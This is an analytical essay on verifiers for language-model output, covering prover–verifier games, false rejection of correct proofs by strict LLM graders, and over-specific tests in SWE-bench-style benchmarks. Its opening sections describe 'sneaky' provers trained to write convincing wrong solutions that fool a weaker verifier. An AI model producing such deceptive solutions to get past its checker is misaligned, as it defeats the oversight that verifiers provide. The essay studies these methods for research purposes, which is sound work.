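The game worked only for some sizes of verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote nonsense. One of them, asked how old a girl's father is, repeatedly promised to define "useful concepts" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier couldn't check the solutions, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They can't rule out poorly chosen training settings in either case.

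A verifier can also learn to judge solutions by their style instead of their correctness. Most of the correct solutions in its training data come from the helpful role and most of the incorrect ones from the sneaky role, so any difference in style between the roles predicts correctness. To see how large the difference was, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell the two roles apart. The classifier's area under the ROC curve (1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing) came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last.

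This matters for acceptance because a verifier that has learned to recognise the sneaky prover's style would reject correct solutions written in that style. The risk seems to have faded by the last round, at least for differences that a very small classifier can detect. But this depends on the reward. Under an alternative reward that gave the prover the verifier's score if the solution fitted the role and a fixed penalty otherwise, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart, and attacks did not take consistently longer in later rounds.

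### What the equilibrium theorem leaves out

Kirchner and colleagues also extend Anil and colleagues' result on equilibria to an idealised version of their own game. They prove that an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness. In such an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy, given that the provers will respond as well as they can to the verifier's choice.

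For one direction, suppose the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and score 1, and every incorrect solution scores 0. The verifier then makes no errors, and the helpful prover already has the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover can't convince the verifier, but it would earn even less by writing a correct solution, so no player gains by changing strategy. For the other direction, suppose some incorrect solution scores above 0. The sneaky prover would switch to it, and the verifier would suffer a loss it could have avoided by committing to a perfect rule.

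The last step assumes that a perfect rule is available. In the theorem, the provers can be any deterministic functions and the verifier has no computational limit, which rules out the case where a trade-off arises. Suppose a small verifier can't distinguish a particular correct solution from a particular incorrect one. It has to give both the same score, and if the two are equally common, a score of 0.5 minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. The verifier is then neither complete nor sound, and someone has to decide which error to prefer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions and that training may not find an equilibrium.

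Even at a perfect equilibrium, the verifier may reject some correct solutions, because completeness here covers only the solutions the helpful prover writes. If a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and the helpful prover always writes A, the verifier can reject B without penalty. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) separates the goal of accepting a designated gold-standard solution from that of accepting a large fraction of all correct solutions.

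### A verifier that learned to reject

Acceptance fell in one set of experiments, but the reason had little to do with how hard the solutions were to check. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and judged whether Python programs met their specifications. Half of the programs were correct. GPT-4o-mini had inserted a bug into each of the others, changing a median of seven characters. In some versions of the game, the verifier questioned one or two GPT-4o provers. In a debate version, one prover argued for the program and another argued against it. The verifier also judged programs without a prover.

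Training ran for eight rounds of expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts. A verifier's attempt counted as successful if it gave the right verdict. The solo verifier and the one in the debate tended to reject programs before training, and training strengthened that tendency.

For example, suppose a verifier accepts 40% of correct programs and 10% of buggy ones. Of 100 programs, half of them correct, it rightly accepts 20 and rightly rejects 45. The next verifier trains on these 65 correct judgments, about 69% of which are rejections, although only half of the programs are buggy. It therefore learns to reject even more often.

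Hammond and Adam-Day countered this by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true one in 80% of the training examples at first, falling steadily to none. This greatly reduced the drop in acceptance and made the solo verifier much more accurate. In every version of the game, it also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. That measure counts both kinds of error, so it doesn't isolate false acceptance, but there is no sign in it that restoring acceptance made the verifiers worse overall. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers avoid this particular problem because their training data always contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions with the true labels.

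The debate version may have had a further bias towards rejection. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that a prover arguing against a program only needs to point to one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. A verifier that finds arguments against a program easier to follow will reject correct programs more often, even if both provers are honest.

Over-rejection can also occur without any training. One of the pairings that *Trust but Verify* tested used Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, as the verifier. Of the answers that survived its challenges without revision, 97.3% were correct, but so were 90.7% of the answers it held back.

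### The legibility tax

The best-known drawback of the prover–verifier game is that the prover ends up less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. According to OpenAI, the game achieved roughly half the improvement of training for correctness alone. The accuracy lost by making a prover's solutions checkable is called the legibility tax.

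The tax measures how many problems the prover solves, whereas false rejection measures how many of its correct solutions the verifier rejects. A prover could solve 60% of problems and have every correct solution accepted, or solve 80% and have half of its correct solutions rejected. False rejections may contribute to the tax, since the reward penalises correct solutions with below-average scores, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

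Another likely cause is that one network played both the helpful and sneaky roles, which Kirchner and colleagues suggest may explain why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. A further likely cause is that the prover has to use a single text both to work out the answer and to justify it. The model trained only for correctness didn't have to write clearly, and it came to solve each question in several ways before its text became largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues therefore think their estimate of the tax may be too pessimistic, and propose letting one model find the answer and another explain it.

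In their decoupled game, Kim and Lee train a solver to give correct answers and then keep it fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them, but must keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong. A second, "sneaky" translator is given the correct answer and writes convincing solutions that end in a wrong one. The solver and translators were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

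| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator, decoupled game | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The solver's and translator's scores differ by a single problem. This is a modest achievement because the decoupled game nearly removes the tax by design. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to repeat it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time. It remains uncertain whether the translations are easy to check, and Kim and Lee ran no human tests and report no acceptance rate.

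Kim and Lee's ordinary game partly reproduces Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after some training within a round. But Kim and Lee used different models, prompts, learning algorithm and verifier loss, and they told the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They also note that the ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of its low accuracy. The 35-point gap between 22.3% and 57.0% is therefore not a second estimate of the 20-point gap in the original.

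One of Kim and Lee's sample translations shows why acceptance needs its own test. The problem is to find the total number of books borrowed from a library if people borrowed 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the faithful translator wrote that 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it calculated the 126 books borrowed today and gave the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same steps and answered 126. Kim and Lee present the shorter version as an improvement in legibility, but a verifier now has to do the addition itself to tell the correct solution from the incorrect one.

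## How many correct proofs do stricter proof checkers reject?

Researchers can directly measure how a verifier's strictness affects its acceptance of correct proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, a measurement the prover–verifier experiments lack. Experts have graded large sets of model-written proofs, so researchers can make an LLM verifier stricter by changing its prompt or running more checks, then calculate the share of correct proofs it rejects from the same set.

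### The arithmetic of a single objection

Huang and colleagues propose pessimistic verification, which checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check reports an error. They argue that a single check may miss the flaw in a hard proof, but a model that reports an error usually has a sound reason. Additional checks should therefore catch many more flawed proofs while rejecting few more correct ones.

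Suppose one check wrongly flags 8% of correct proofs and catches 60% of flawed ones. If a proof must pass n independent checks, a correct proof is accepted with probability 0.92ⁿ and a flawed one with probability 0.4ⁿ. Five checks then accept 66% of correct proofs and 1% of flawed ones. Youden's J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is highest with three checks. If correct and flawed proofs are equally common, each additional check after the third rejects more correct proofs than flawed ones.

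Checks by the same model on the same proof are unlikely to be independent. Suppose instead that all checks flag the same 5% of correct proofs, perhaps because those proofs use an unusual convention, and all miss the flaw in the same 30% of flawed proofs. On all other proofs, the checks are independent, with error rates that keep the totals for a single check at 8% and 60%.

| Checks | Independent: correct / flawed accepted | J | Correlated: correct / flawed accepted | J |
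|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% / 40% | 0.52 | 92% / 40% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 85% / 16% | 0.69 | 89% / 31% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 78% / 6% | 0.71 | 86% / 30% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 66% / 1% | 0.65 | 81% / 30% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 43% / 0.01% | 0.43 | 69% / 30% | 0.39 |

When checks make correlated errors, repeating them rejects fewer additional correct proofs but also catches fewer additional flawed ones. In this example, the second effect is larger. False acceptance can't fall below 30%, because repetition can't reveal flaws that every check misses, while each added check still rejects some correct proofs at random. Five correlated checks therefore score slightly worse on J than one. By contrast, if the checks always accepted the same 92% of correct proofs but caught flaws at random, five checks would still accept 92% of correct proofs and only 1% of flawed ones.

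### How correlated real checks are

The verifier that the developers of *AdvancedMathBench* trained on expert annotations shows very strong correlation. In a single pass, it accepted 81.4% of correct proofs and caught 77.0% of flawed ones. The developers then ran eight passes and accepted a proof only if all eight approved. Eight independent passes would have accepted just 19% of correct proofs and caught practically every flawed one. The actual figures were 79.4% and 85.0%. (The test set had only 94 proofs. If about half of them were correct, the two-point fall in acceptance amounts to a single proof.)

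Untrained models also tend to repeat their verdicts. Naik and colleagues asked each model to judge every proof three times with the same prompt. On ProofBench, a set of olympiad proofs, the open-source model Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 75.5%. Its three verdicts agreed on 76.8% of proofs, compared with the 45% expected if it had made independent errors at a rate of 24.5% on every proof.

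In the independent version of the worked example, a majority vote of five checks would do better than a single check on both measures, accepting more than 99% of correct proofs and catching 68% of flawed ones. But Huang and colleagues found that majority voting barely changed a verifier's performance, while pessimistic verification kept improving it as they added checks. This is probably because some flaws are harder to find than others. If each check has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, a majority of five checks will usually miss it, but there is a 67% chance that at least one will find it.

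### The measured cost of repeated checks

Huang and colleagues tested three ways to run the checks:

- The simple variant repeats a check of the whole proof n times.
- The vertical variant splits the proof into chunks of at most k lines and checks each chunk once, with the full proof as context.
- The progressive variant checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With n levels, it makes at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks.

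The progressive variant is meant to save effort by first checking each whole proof quickly for obvious failures, then closely reading only the proofs that pass. With three levels and a minimum chunk size of 6 lines, it makes at most seven checks. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ran it on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded proofs of olympiad problems. It accepted 85.0% of correct proofs, down from 91.7% with a single check, and 18.4% of flawed proofs, down from about 34%.

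The table compares this with other measured results. The last column gives an estimate of d, the distance between the mean scores of correct and flawed proofs, based on the earlier formula for normal scores. If a verifier only moves along its ROC curve, d stays the same.

| Verifier | Test set | Correct accepted | Flawed accepted | J | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check (Huang and colleagues) | IMO-GradingBench | 91.7% | 34%* | 0.58 | 1.8 |
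| GPT-5-mini, progressive, up to 7 checks (Huang and colleagues) | IMO-GradingBench | 85.0% | 18.4% | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 12 checks with varied prompts, 8 approvals needed (Naik and colleagues) | IMO-GradingBench | 86% | 14% | 0.72 | 2.2 |
| Trained verifier, one pass (*AdvancedMathBench*) | 94 advanced proofs | 81.4% | 23.0% | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Trained verifier, all 8 passes must accept (*AdvancedMathBench*) | 94 advanced proofs | 79.4% | 15.0% | 0.64 | 1.9 |

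Values marked with an asterisk (*) are calculated from the acceptance rate and the balanced F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the share of flawed proofs caught.

Most of the change in GPT-5-mini's results looks like a move along the curve, as one would expect if a verifier became stricter without getting better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones. The model behind d predicts that GPT-5-mini would accept about 82% of correct proofs if a higher threshold alone had reduced its acceptance of flawed proofs to 18.4%. The progressive variant accepted 85%, so the closer reading seems to have kept acceptance about 3 points higher.

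The choice of variant affects token use more than accuracy. On a 300-proof subset, GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 rose from 0.78 with one check to 0.85 with the progressive variant and 0.87 with 12 whole-proof checks. The progressive variant used 2.4 times as many tokens as one check, and the 12 whole-proof checks used 12 times as many. Weaker models gained more. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, rose from 0.52 to 0.79 with the progressive variant. But Huang and colleagues also report that weaker models' acceptance of correct proofs tended to fall more.

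### Training data can have the same effect

Changing a verifier's training data can also move it along its curve. At one stage, the verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* accepted 66.1% of correct proofs and caught 72.1% of flawed ones. Its developers then added more expert-annotated proofs, which they had selected for being hard to judge. Most of these were flawed. After this change, the verifier caught 79.8% of flawed proofs but accepted only 56.8% of correct ones, and d stayed at 1.0. The additional data seem to have made it more likely to reject proofs without making it better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones.

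The developers then added about 1,200 correct proofs to the training data. They had the models that wrote flawed proofs revise them using the experts' suggested corrections, and kept the revisions that passed a check by stronger models. Acceptance rose to 81.4%, while the share of flawed proofs caught fell only to 77.0%, so d rose to 1.6 and the trade-off itself improved. This may be because a repaired proof shares most of its text with the flawed original, so the verifier has to learn what is wrong with the original and can't rely on its style. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the simpler benefit of training on more correct proofs.

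### Prompts that only look for errors

A prompt can make a verifier stricter without repetition. Naik and colleagues compared three existing grading prompts and found that GIMO, which requires strict step-by-step evaluation, made models reject many more correct proofs. GIMO brought false acceptance close to zero for most models, but GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. They suggest that a verifier checking each step may miss the wider structure of a proof, which can resolve an apparent local inconsistency.

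A verifier that rejects nearly every proof will have a low false-acceptance rate even if it can't find the actual errors. To test whether small models can find them, Naik and colleagues took 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using the reference solution and grading rubric. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then rewrote a set of prompts until, for nearly every proof, at least one prompt led the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to the described error. The model found 137 of the 140 errors using the final 12 prompts, and 108 using only the strictest one, "Extreme Skeptic".

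This search rewarded only error detection, and the prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs on the full benchmark. Rejecting a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts does would reject at least that many. The prompts' wording helps explain the high rate. "Extreme Skeptic" makes rejection the default and requires that no claim be left unjustified, "however obvious it seems". A proof that omits a routine step fails that standard even if every mathematician would accept it.

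In a second search, the agent started from these prompts and tried to maximise balanced accuracy, so rejecting a correct proof now lowered its score. This search produced the ensemble described earlier, which accepts a proof if at least 8 of its 12 checks approve. A general grading prompt runs five times, and seven specialised prompts run once each to check, for example, whether every theorem's conditions hold or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asks. The new sceptical prompt includes instructions to look for "real flaws, not nitpicks" and to accept gaps that a reader could easily fill.

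With this ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 14% of correct proofs and accepted 14% of flawed ones. It rejected a smaller share of correct proofs than any other verifier in the comparison, including the frontier models, although GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort accepted only 5% of flawed proofs. The 1,000 test proofs include the 200 used to guide the search, so these results may look better than they would on new proofs. But the ensemble also worked on other proofs and with models that were not used in the search. On ProofBench, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

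Part of the gain seems to come from variety among the checks. Naik and colleagues also ran the best single prompt 12 times, and this did worse than the ensemble even though they chose the best voting threshold after seeing the results. Merging the prompts into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. The researchers attribute the ensemble's advantage to lower correlation, since repeated runs of one prompt tend to be unreliable on the same proofs, while different prompts examine different aspects of a proof.

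### Checks on a rewritten proof

Another way to vary the checks is to change what the verifier reads. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have an LLM rewrite a proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The LLM then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. In one example, a proof showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, but later treated this as if it meant that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The verifier caught the error when the two statements appeared together in one module.

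Module-by-module checking could produce many trivial objections, so a further LLM call, the calibrator, filters all the reported errors, keeping those that matter under a strictness standard the user sets. The whole procedure runs k times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it. An extra run can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the number of false rejections cannot fall as k grows.

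Barkallah and colleagues varied k from 1 to 8 on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written solutions to competition problems in which experts had marked every step as right or wrong. They compared their modular method with a verifier that reads the original proof, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. At k = 8, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. Its advantage was less clear for whole proofs. It caught more of the flawed ones, but at some settings a smaller share of its rejections was justified.

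These results are hard to convert into acceptance rates because they are reported as precision (the share of flagged items that are really wrong) and recall (the share of wrong items that the verifier flags). Precision depends on the share of flawed proofs in the test set. A verifier with 90% precision and 90% recall on whole proofs rejects 10% of the correct ones if half of the proofs are flawed, but 40% if 80% are flawed.

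The research-level tests provide even less evidence about acceptance. One uses 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error, so it contains no paper known to be correct. Another uses 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians referee attempts at research problems, and only three of these are correct. The second test does provide evidence about correlation, however. A single run of the ordinary verifier, now using GPT-5.5, found 54% of the errors that the referees had reported, and additional runs found almost nothing new. For the modular verifier, additional runs raised the share from 66% to 71%.

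### Why verifiers reject valid proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* sorts wrongly rejected proofs into two main groups. In over-strict penalisation, the verifier rejects a proof for omitting conventional steps or for a harmless flaw in presentation, as with the stability argument that left out a routine derivation. In an interpretation mismatch, the verifier adopts one reading of an object or convention and rejects a proof that uses an equivalent one, such as the Borel-set proof that used closed intervals.

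| | GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs rejected | 95 | 17 |
| Over-strict penalisation | 94 (98.9%) | 12 (70.6%) |
| Interpretation mismatch | 0 | 5 (29.4%) |
| Other | 1 (1.1%) | 0 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 112 | 251 |

Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open-source model, rejected few valid proofs mainly because it rejected few proofs of any kind. The difference in mismatches is based on five proofs, and the groups overlap because the definition of over-strict penalisation also includes rejecting an equivalent boundary convention. The evidence is stronger that nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from demanding too much detail. One would expect this error from a verifier that has become sensitive to the wrong features of a proof, but comparing two models can't show that hardening caused it.

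Part of the strictness comes from the instructions. The benchmark's prompt tells the verifier to accept a claim only if the proof adequately justifies it, and to "judge conservatively" when a step is plausible but under-justified. A model that follows these instructions closely will reject some proofs that experts consider complete. Huang and colleagues instead told their verifiers to accept proofs with minor, easily fixable issues.

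The prompts may also help explain why the two papers disagree. Huang and colleagues found that strong and weak models accepted nearly the same share of correct proofs and differed mainly in how many flawed ones they caught. On the harder material in *AdvancedMathBench*, acceptance of correct proofs ranged from 66.9% for GPT-5.2 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which caught only 37.9% of flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% and caught 73.3%. Acceptance rates measured on olympiad proofs therefore may not hold for university mathematics, where proofs rely more on results and conventions that the reader is expected to know.

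### When the strict verifier was right

All these false-rejection rates assume that the human grades are correct. Huang and colleagues checked this by reading a sample of proofs that graders had given full marks but their progressive verifier had rejected. They judged whether the verifier had found a critical error, a minor error that is easy to fix, or no real error.

| Verifier | Rejections reviewed | Critical error | Minor error | No real error |
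|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

One of the proofs with a critical error concerns perfect powers, numbers such as 8 or 25 that are a whole number raised to a power of at least 2. The proof relies on the claim that beyond some point, no perfect power lies strictly between two consecutive squares. The argument for this claim bounds the number of whole numbers in certain intervals by the intervals' total length, but even a very short interval can contain a whole number. The claim is also false, since every cube that isn't a square lies between two consecutive squares, and there are infinitely many such cubes. The theorem is still true, because it requires only that infinitely many gaps between consecutive squares contain no perfect power. The human graders gave the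 proof 7 out of 7, even though it depends on the false claim as written.

The line between critical and minor errors is less clear. Another full-mark proof tries to construct two polynomials that satisfy a given equation, and GPT-5-mini rejected it for an algebraic slip. Huang and colleagues call the slip a typo because changing one constant from −1 to 3 repairs the construction. But without that change, the polynomials given as the answer don't satisfy the equation, so a grader could reasonably call the rejection correct.

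If GPT-5-mini's 20 reviewed cases are typical, its false-rejection rate of 15% is a large overestimate. Of every 100 proofs with full marks, it would reject 15, of which about 7 or 8 have a critical error, 4 or 5 have a minor one and 3 have no errors. Excluding proofs with critical errors lowers the rate to about 8%, and also excluding those with minor errors lowers it to about 3%. The same correction would change little for Qwen3-30B-A3B, because 18 of its 20 reviewed rejections had no real basis.

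This doesn't show that the additional checks don't reject more of strong models' correct proofs. Some of the proofs that a single check rejects must also have real errors, so its rate of 8.3% is probably too high. The reviewers were assessing their own method and looked only at rejected proofs, so their corrections could only make the verifier's rejections look more justified.

The review seems to conflict with *AdvancedMathBench*, which classes 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of valid proofs as over-strict. *AdvancedMathBench* treats the expert labels as correct, so it has no category for rejections that were right. But its labels may be more reliable than the olympiad grades. Before deciding, the experts could see several model-written critiques of each proof, which they were told not to trust by default, and they had to examine the whole argument. They labelled a proof fully correct only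 if it had no errors, including minor ones they considered repairable. The olympiad graders may have missed errors that an expert would have recognised once a model had pointed them out.

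## How many correct programs do stricter tests reject?

An expert has to reread a proof to decide whether a verifier was right to reject it. Rejections by a test suite are easier to review, because the failing test shows the input and the expected result, and a reader can compare that result with the task's requirements.

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, which take their tasks from public software projects. Each task consists of a project's code and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The prover writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests used to judge it. Those tests come from the change the project's developers made to resolve the issue, and that change serves as the reference patch. A task qualifies if its tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding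 Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows a patch can pass, but not that every correct patch will pass or that every incorrect one will fail.

Tests accept wrong patches mainly because they leave cases out. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the astronomy library Astropy, where a file reader should recognise the missing-value marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The original tests tried only "NO" and "no", so they accepted a patch that fails on "No".

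Over-specific tests reject correct patches because they check details that neither the issue nor the existing code determines. In a task from the data library pandas, the issue asks for a warning that one kind of input will stop working, but doesn't give the wording. The hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. Zhang and colleagues looked at eight attempts by one model, all of which added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the developers' sentence, and four others failed only this test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a task whose instructions led two coding agents to report an application's name as "Sample.app". The test expects "Sample" because the reference patch removes the ending, which the instructions don't mention.

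### How often the original tests reject correct patches

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI chose after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for faults like these. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that many faults had survived. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

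That rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because an over-specific test can itself make a model keep failing. If none of those tasks had a fault, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16%.

OpenAI's second audit, in July 2026, found flaws in about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of the benchmark as a result, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. NeuronFeed lists overly strict tests as one of four kinds of fault, so the share of tasks with over-specific tests is probably below 30%.

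Zhang and colleagues looked only for over-specific tests, in a training collection called SWE-Gym. Two LLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared every check in the tests with the issue. When either model flagged a check as possibly over-specific, both wrote patches that followed the issue but differed from the reference on that point, and ran the tests on them. A task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected a patch that the model that wrote it judged to be a reasonable reading of the issue. Of the 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were faulty. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for.

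The figure may be somewhat high. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspected checks without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed in 33 cases that the issue and the code left the matter open. But other evidence suggests that the missing information did make patches fail. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the issue, the model they were testing solved the task in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. The average didn't change on unaltered tasks that they remeasured.

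The audit also shows that the fault rate depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the model never solved were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. OpenAI's first audit selected tasks in much the same way as the never-solved group, which helps explain the high fault rate it found.

### Hardening the tests

SWE-ABS, the method of Yu and colleagues, adds tests to SWE-bench Verified in two stages, with GPT-5 doing the writing. In the first stage:

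1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes further tests for unusual cases.
2. It then reviews its own tests for anything tied to the reference patch, such as an exact error message or an order of results that the issue doesn't require, and loosens what it finds. The reference patch must still pass.
3. A program traces which lines of code affect the patched lines or depend on them, within the same function or class.
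4. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run yet.

A test can run a line without catching a mistake in it. In the second stage, GPT-5 therefore writes up to two variants of the reference patch for each task, which are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. A majority vote of three LLM judgements decides whether each variant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. If a wrong variant passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If a variant turns out to be equivalent to the reference but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

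The last step is meant to protect correct patches, but it gives them little protection. A variant counts as correct only if it behaves like the reference, but many over-specific tests reject patches that behave differently in ways the issue allows. Yu and colleagues' example of an equivalent variant differs from the reference only in a missing comment, which no test could detect.

The first stage also does not fully loosen the tests. In another of their examples, a generated test required an exact error message. The revised test accepts any message that contains the relevant column names and the words "expected", "found" and "first column". A patch whose message explained the same problem without those words would still fail.

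Yu and colleagues ran the hardened suites on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all written by the 30 highest-scoring coding agents. They also inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand, and revised or removed tests tied to the reference patch in 53 tasks. The table includes an earlier method, UTBoost, for comparison.

| Added tests | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Patches newly rejected | Average fall in agents' scores |
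|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out the 53 tasks | 206 | 1,683 | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS, with the 53 tasks revised | 251 | 2,184 | 14.6 points |

The 2,184 rejections are 19.8% of the patches. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Most of the extra strictness came from simply asking GPT-5 for more tests, which lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. Adding tests for unvisited lines lowered them by another 1 point, and adding tests against wrong variants lowered them by another 3.3.

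### A correct patch that fails

One of the 53 tasks comes from pytest, a program that runs tests for other software. Python's `-bb` option raises an error whenever raw bytes are implicitly converted to text. With this option on, pytest crashed when displaying a test parameter made of bytes. The reference patch fixes this by passing the parameter through an existing function, `saferepr`, which safely converts any value to text. It also limits the function's output to 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention a limit, and the function's default is 240.

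Consider an alternative patch that makes the same call but keeps the default limit.

| Parameter to display | Original code | Reference patch | Alternative patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bytes, with `-bb` on | Crashes | Displays them | Displays them |
| A text of 100 letters | Displays all of it | Shortens it to 42 characters | Displays all of it |

Both patches fix the crash. But one of the generated tests displays a 100-letter text parameter and requires the output to be at most 42 characters long, so the alternative fails. The alternative is arguably the better patch, because it leaves the display of long texts unchanged. A fair test would run pytest with `-bb` and check that it finishes and shows the bytes.

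This test got through even though GPT-5 had instructions to remove anything tied to the reference patch. It also passes the most obvious check on a new test, running it on the reference patch, because the number 42 came from that patch.

### Faulty tasks and rejected patches

Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. That figure is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Suppose ten tasks in a hundred have an over-specific test and every task has the same number of correct patches. The false-rejection rate is 10% if those tests reject all the correct patches for their tasks, but 1% if they reject one in ten.

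The figure also describes the tests before revision, while the 2,184 rejections come from the revised ones. The 53 revised tasks still account for 501 of those rejections (the third row of the table minus the second), or about 9.5 per task, compared with 3.8 for the other 447. There may be more ways to get these tasks wrong, but some of the revised tests may still be too strict.

Two of the researchers manually sorted 100 newly rejected patches by cause of failure. They found 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes, 7 mismatched data types, 6 mishandled boundary cases, 1 off-by-one error and 4 other errors. They had no category for correct patches, so their study doesn't show how many correct patches the stricter tests reject.

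Many of the errors are clear. In one task, a "save as new" button in the web framework Django should appear for users who have permission to add records. One agent's patch also required permission to change records, which contradicts the issue. In another task, Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which Python requires to be text, so the reference patch converts the password to text. A new test uses a number as the password, and 25 patches that had passed the original tests fail it because they leave out the conversion.

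But the false-rejection rate depends heavily on how many of the rejected patches were correct, which can't be determined from a few clear examples. Suppose all 8,857 patches that still passed were correct. If a tenth of the 2,184 rejected patches were also correct, the new tests would reject about 2% of correct patches. If half were, they would reject 11%. The higher figure is plausible. Gupta and Joshi report a study of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed extended ones proved wrong on inspection. However, exercises differ from software projects, and nobody has done the same count for SWE-ABS. Both calculations also leave out any correct patches that the original tests had already rejected.

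Zhang and colleagues come closer to counting patches. They chose 20 SWE-Gym tasks that their model sometimes solved and that had over-specific checks, all of which they could switch off. They then reran the tests without those checks on the model's 515 rejected patches, and 153 (30%) passed. Those 153 had been rejected only because of checks that the issue didn't justify. The 30% is a share of rejected patches, not of correct ones, so it isn't a false-rejection rate either, and some of the 153 may be wrong in ways the remaining tests miss.

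Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, recommend that evaluations record how many valid patches a set of tests accepts as well as how many faults it finds. For SWE-ABS, that would mean labelling samples of both the rejected and accepted patches as correct or incorrect.

### Tests that reject the reference patch

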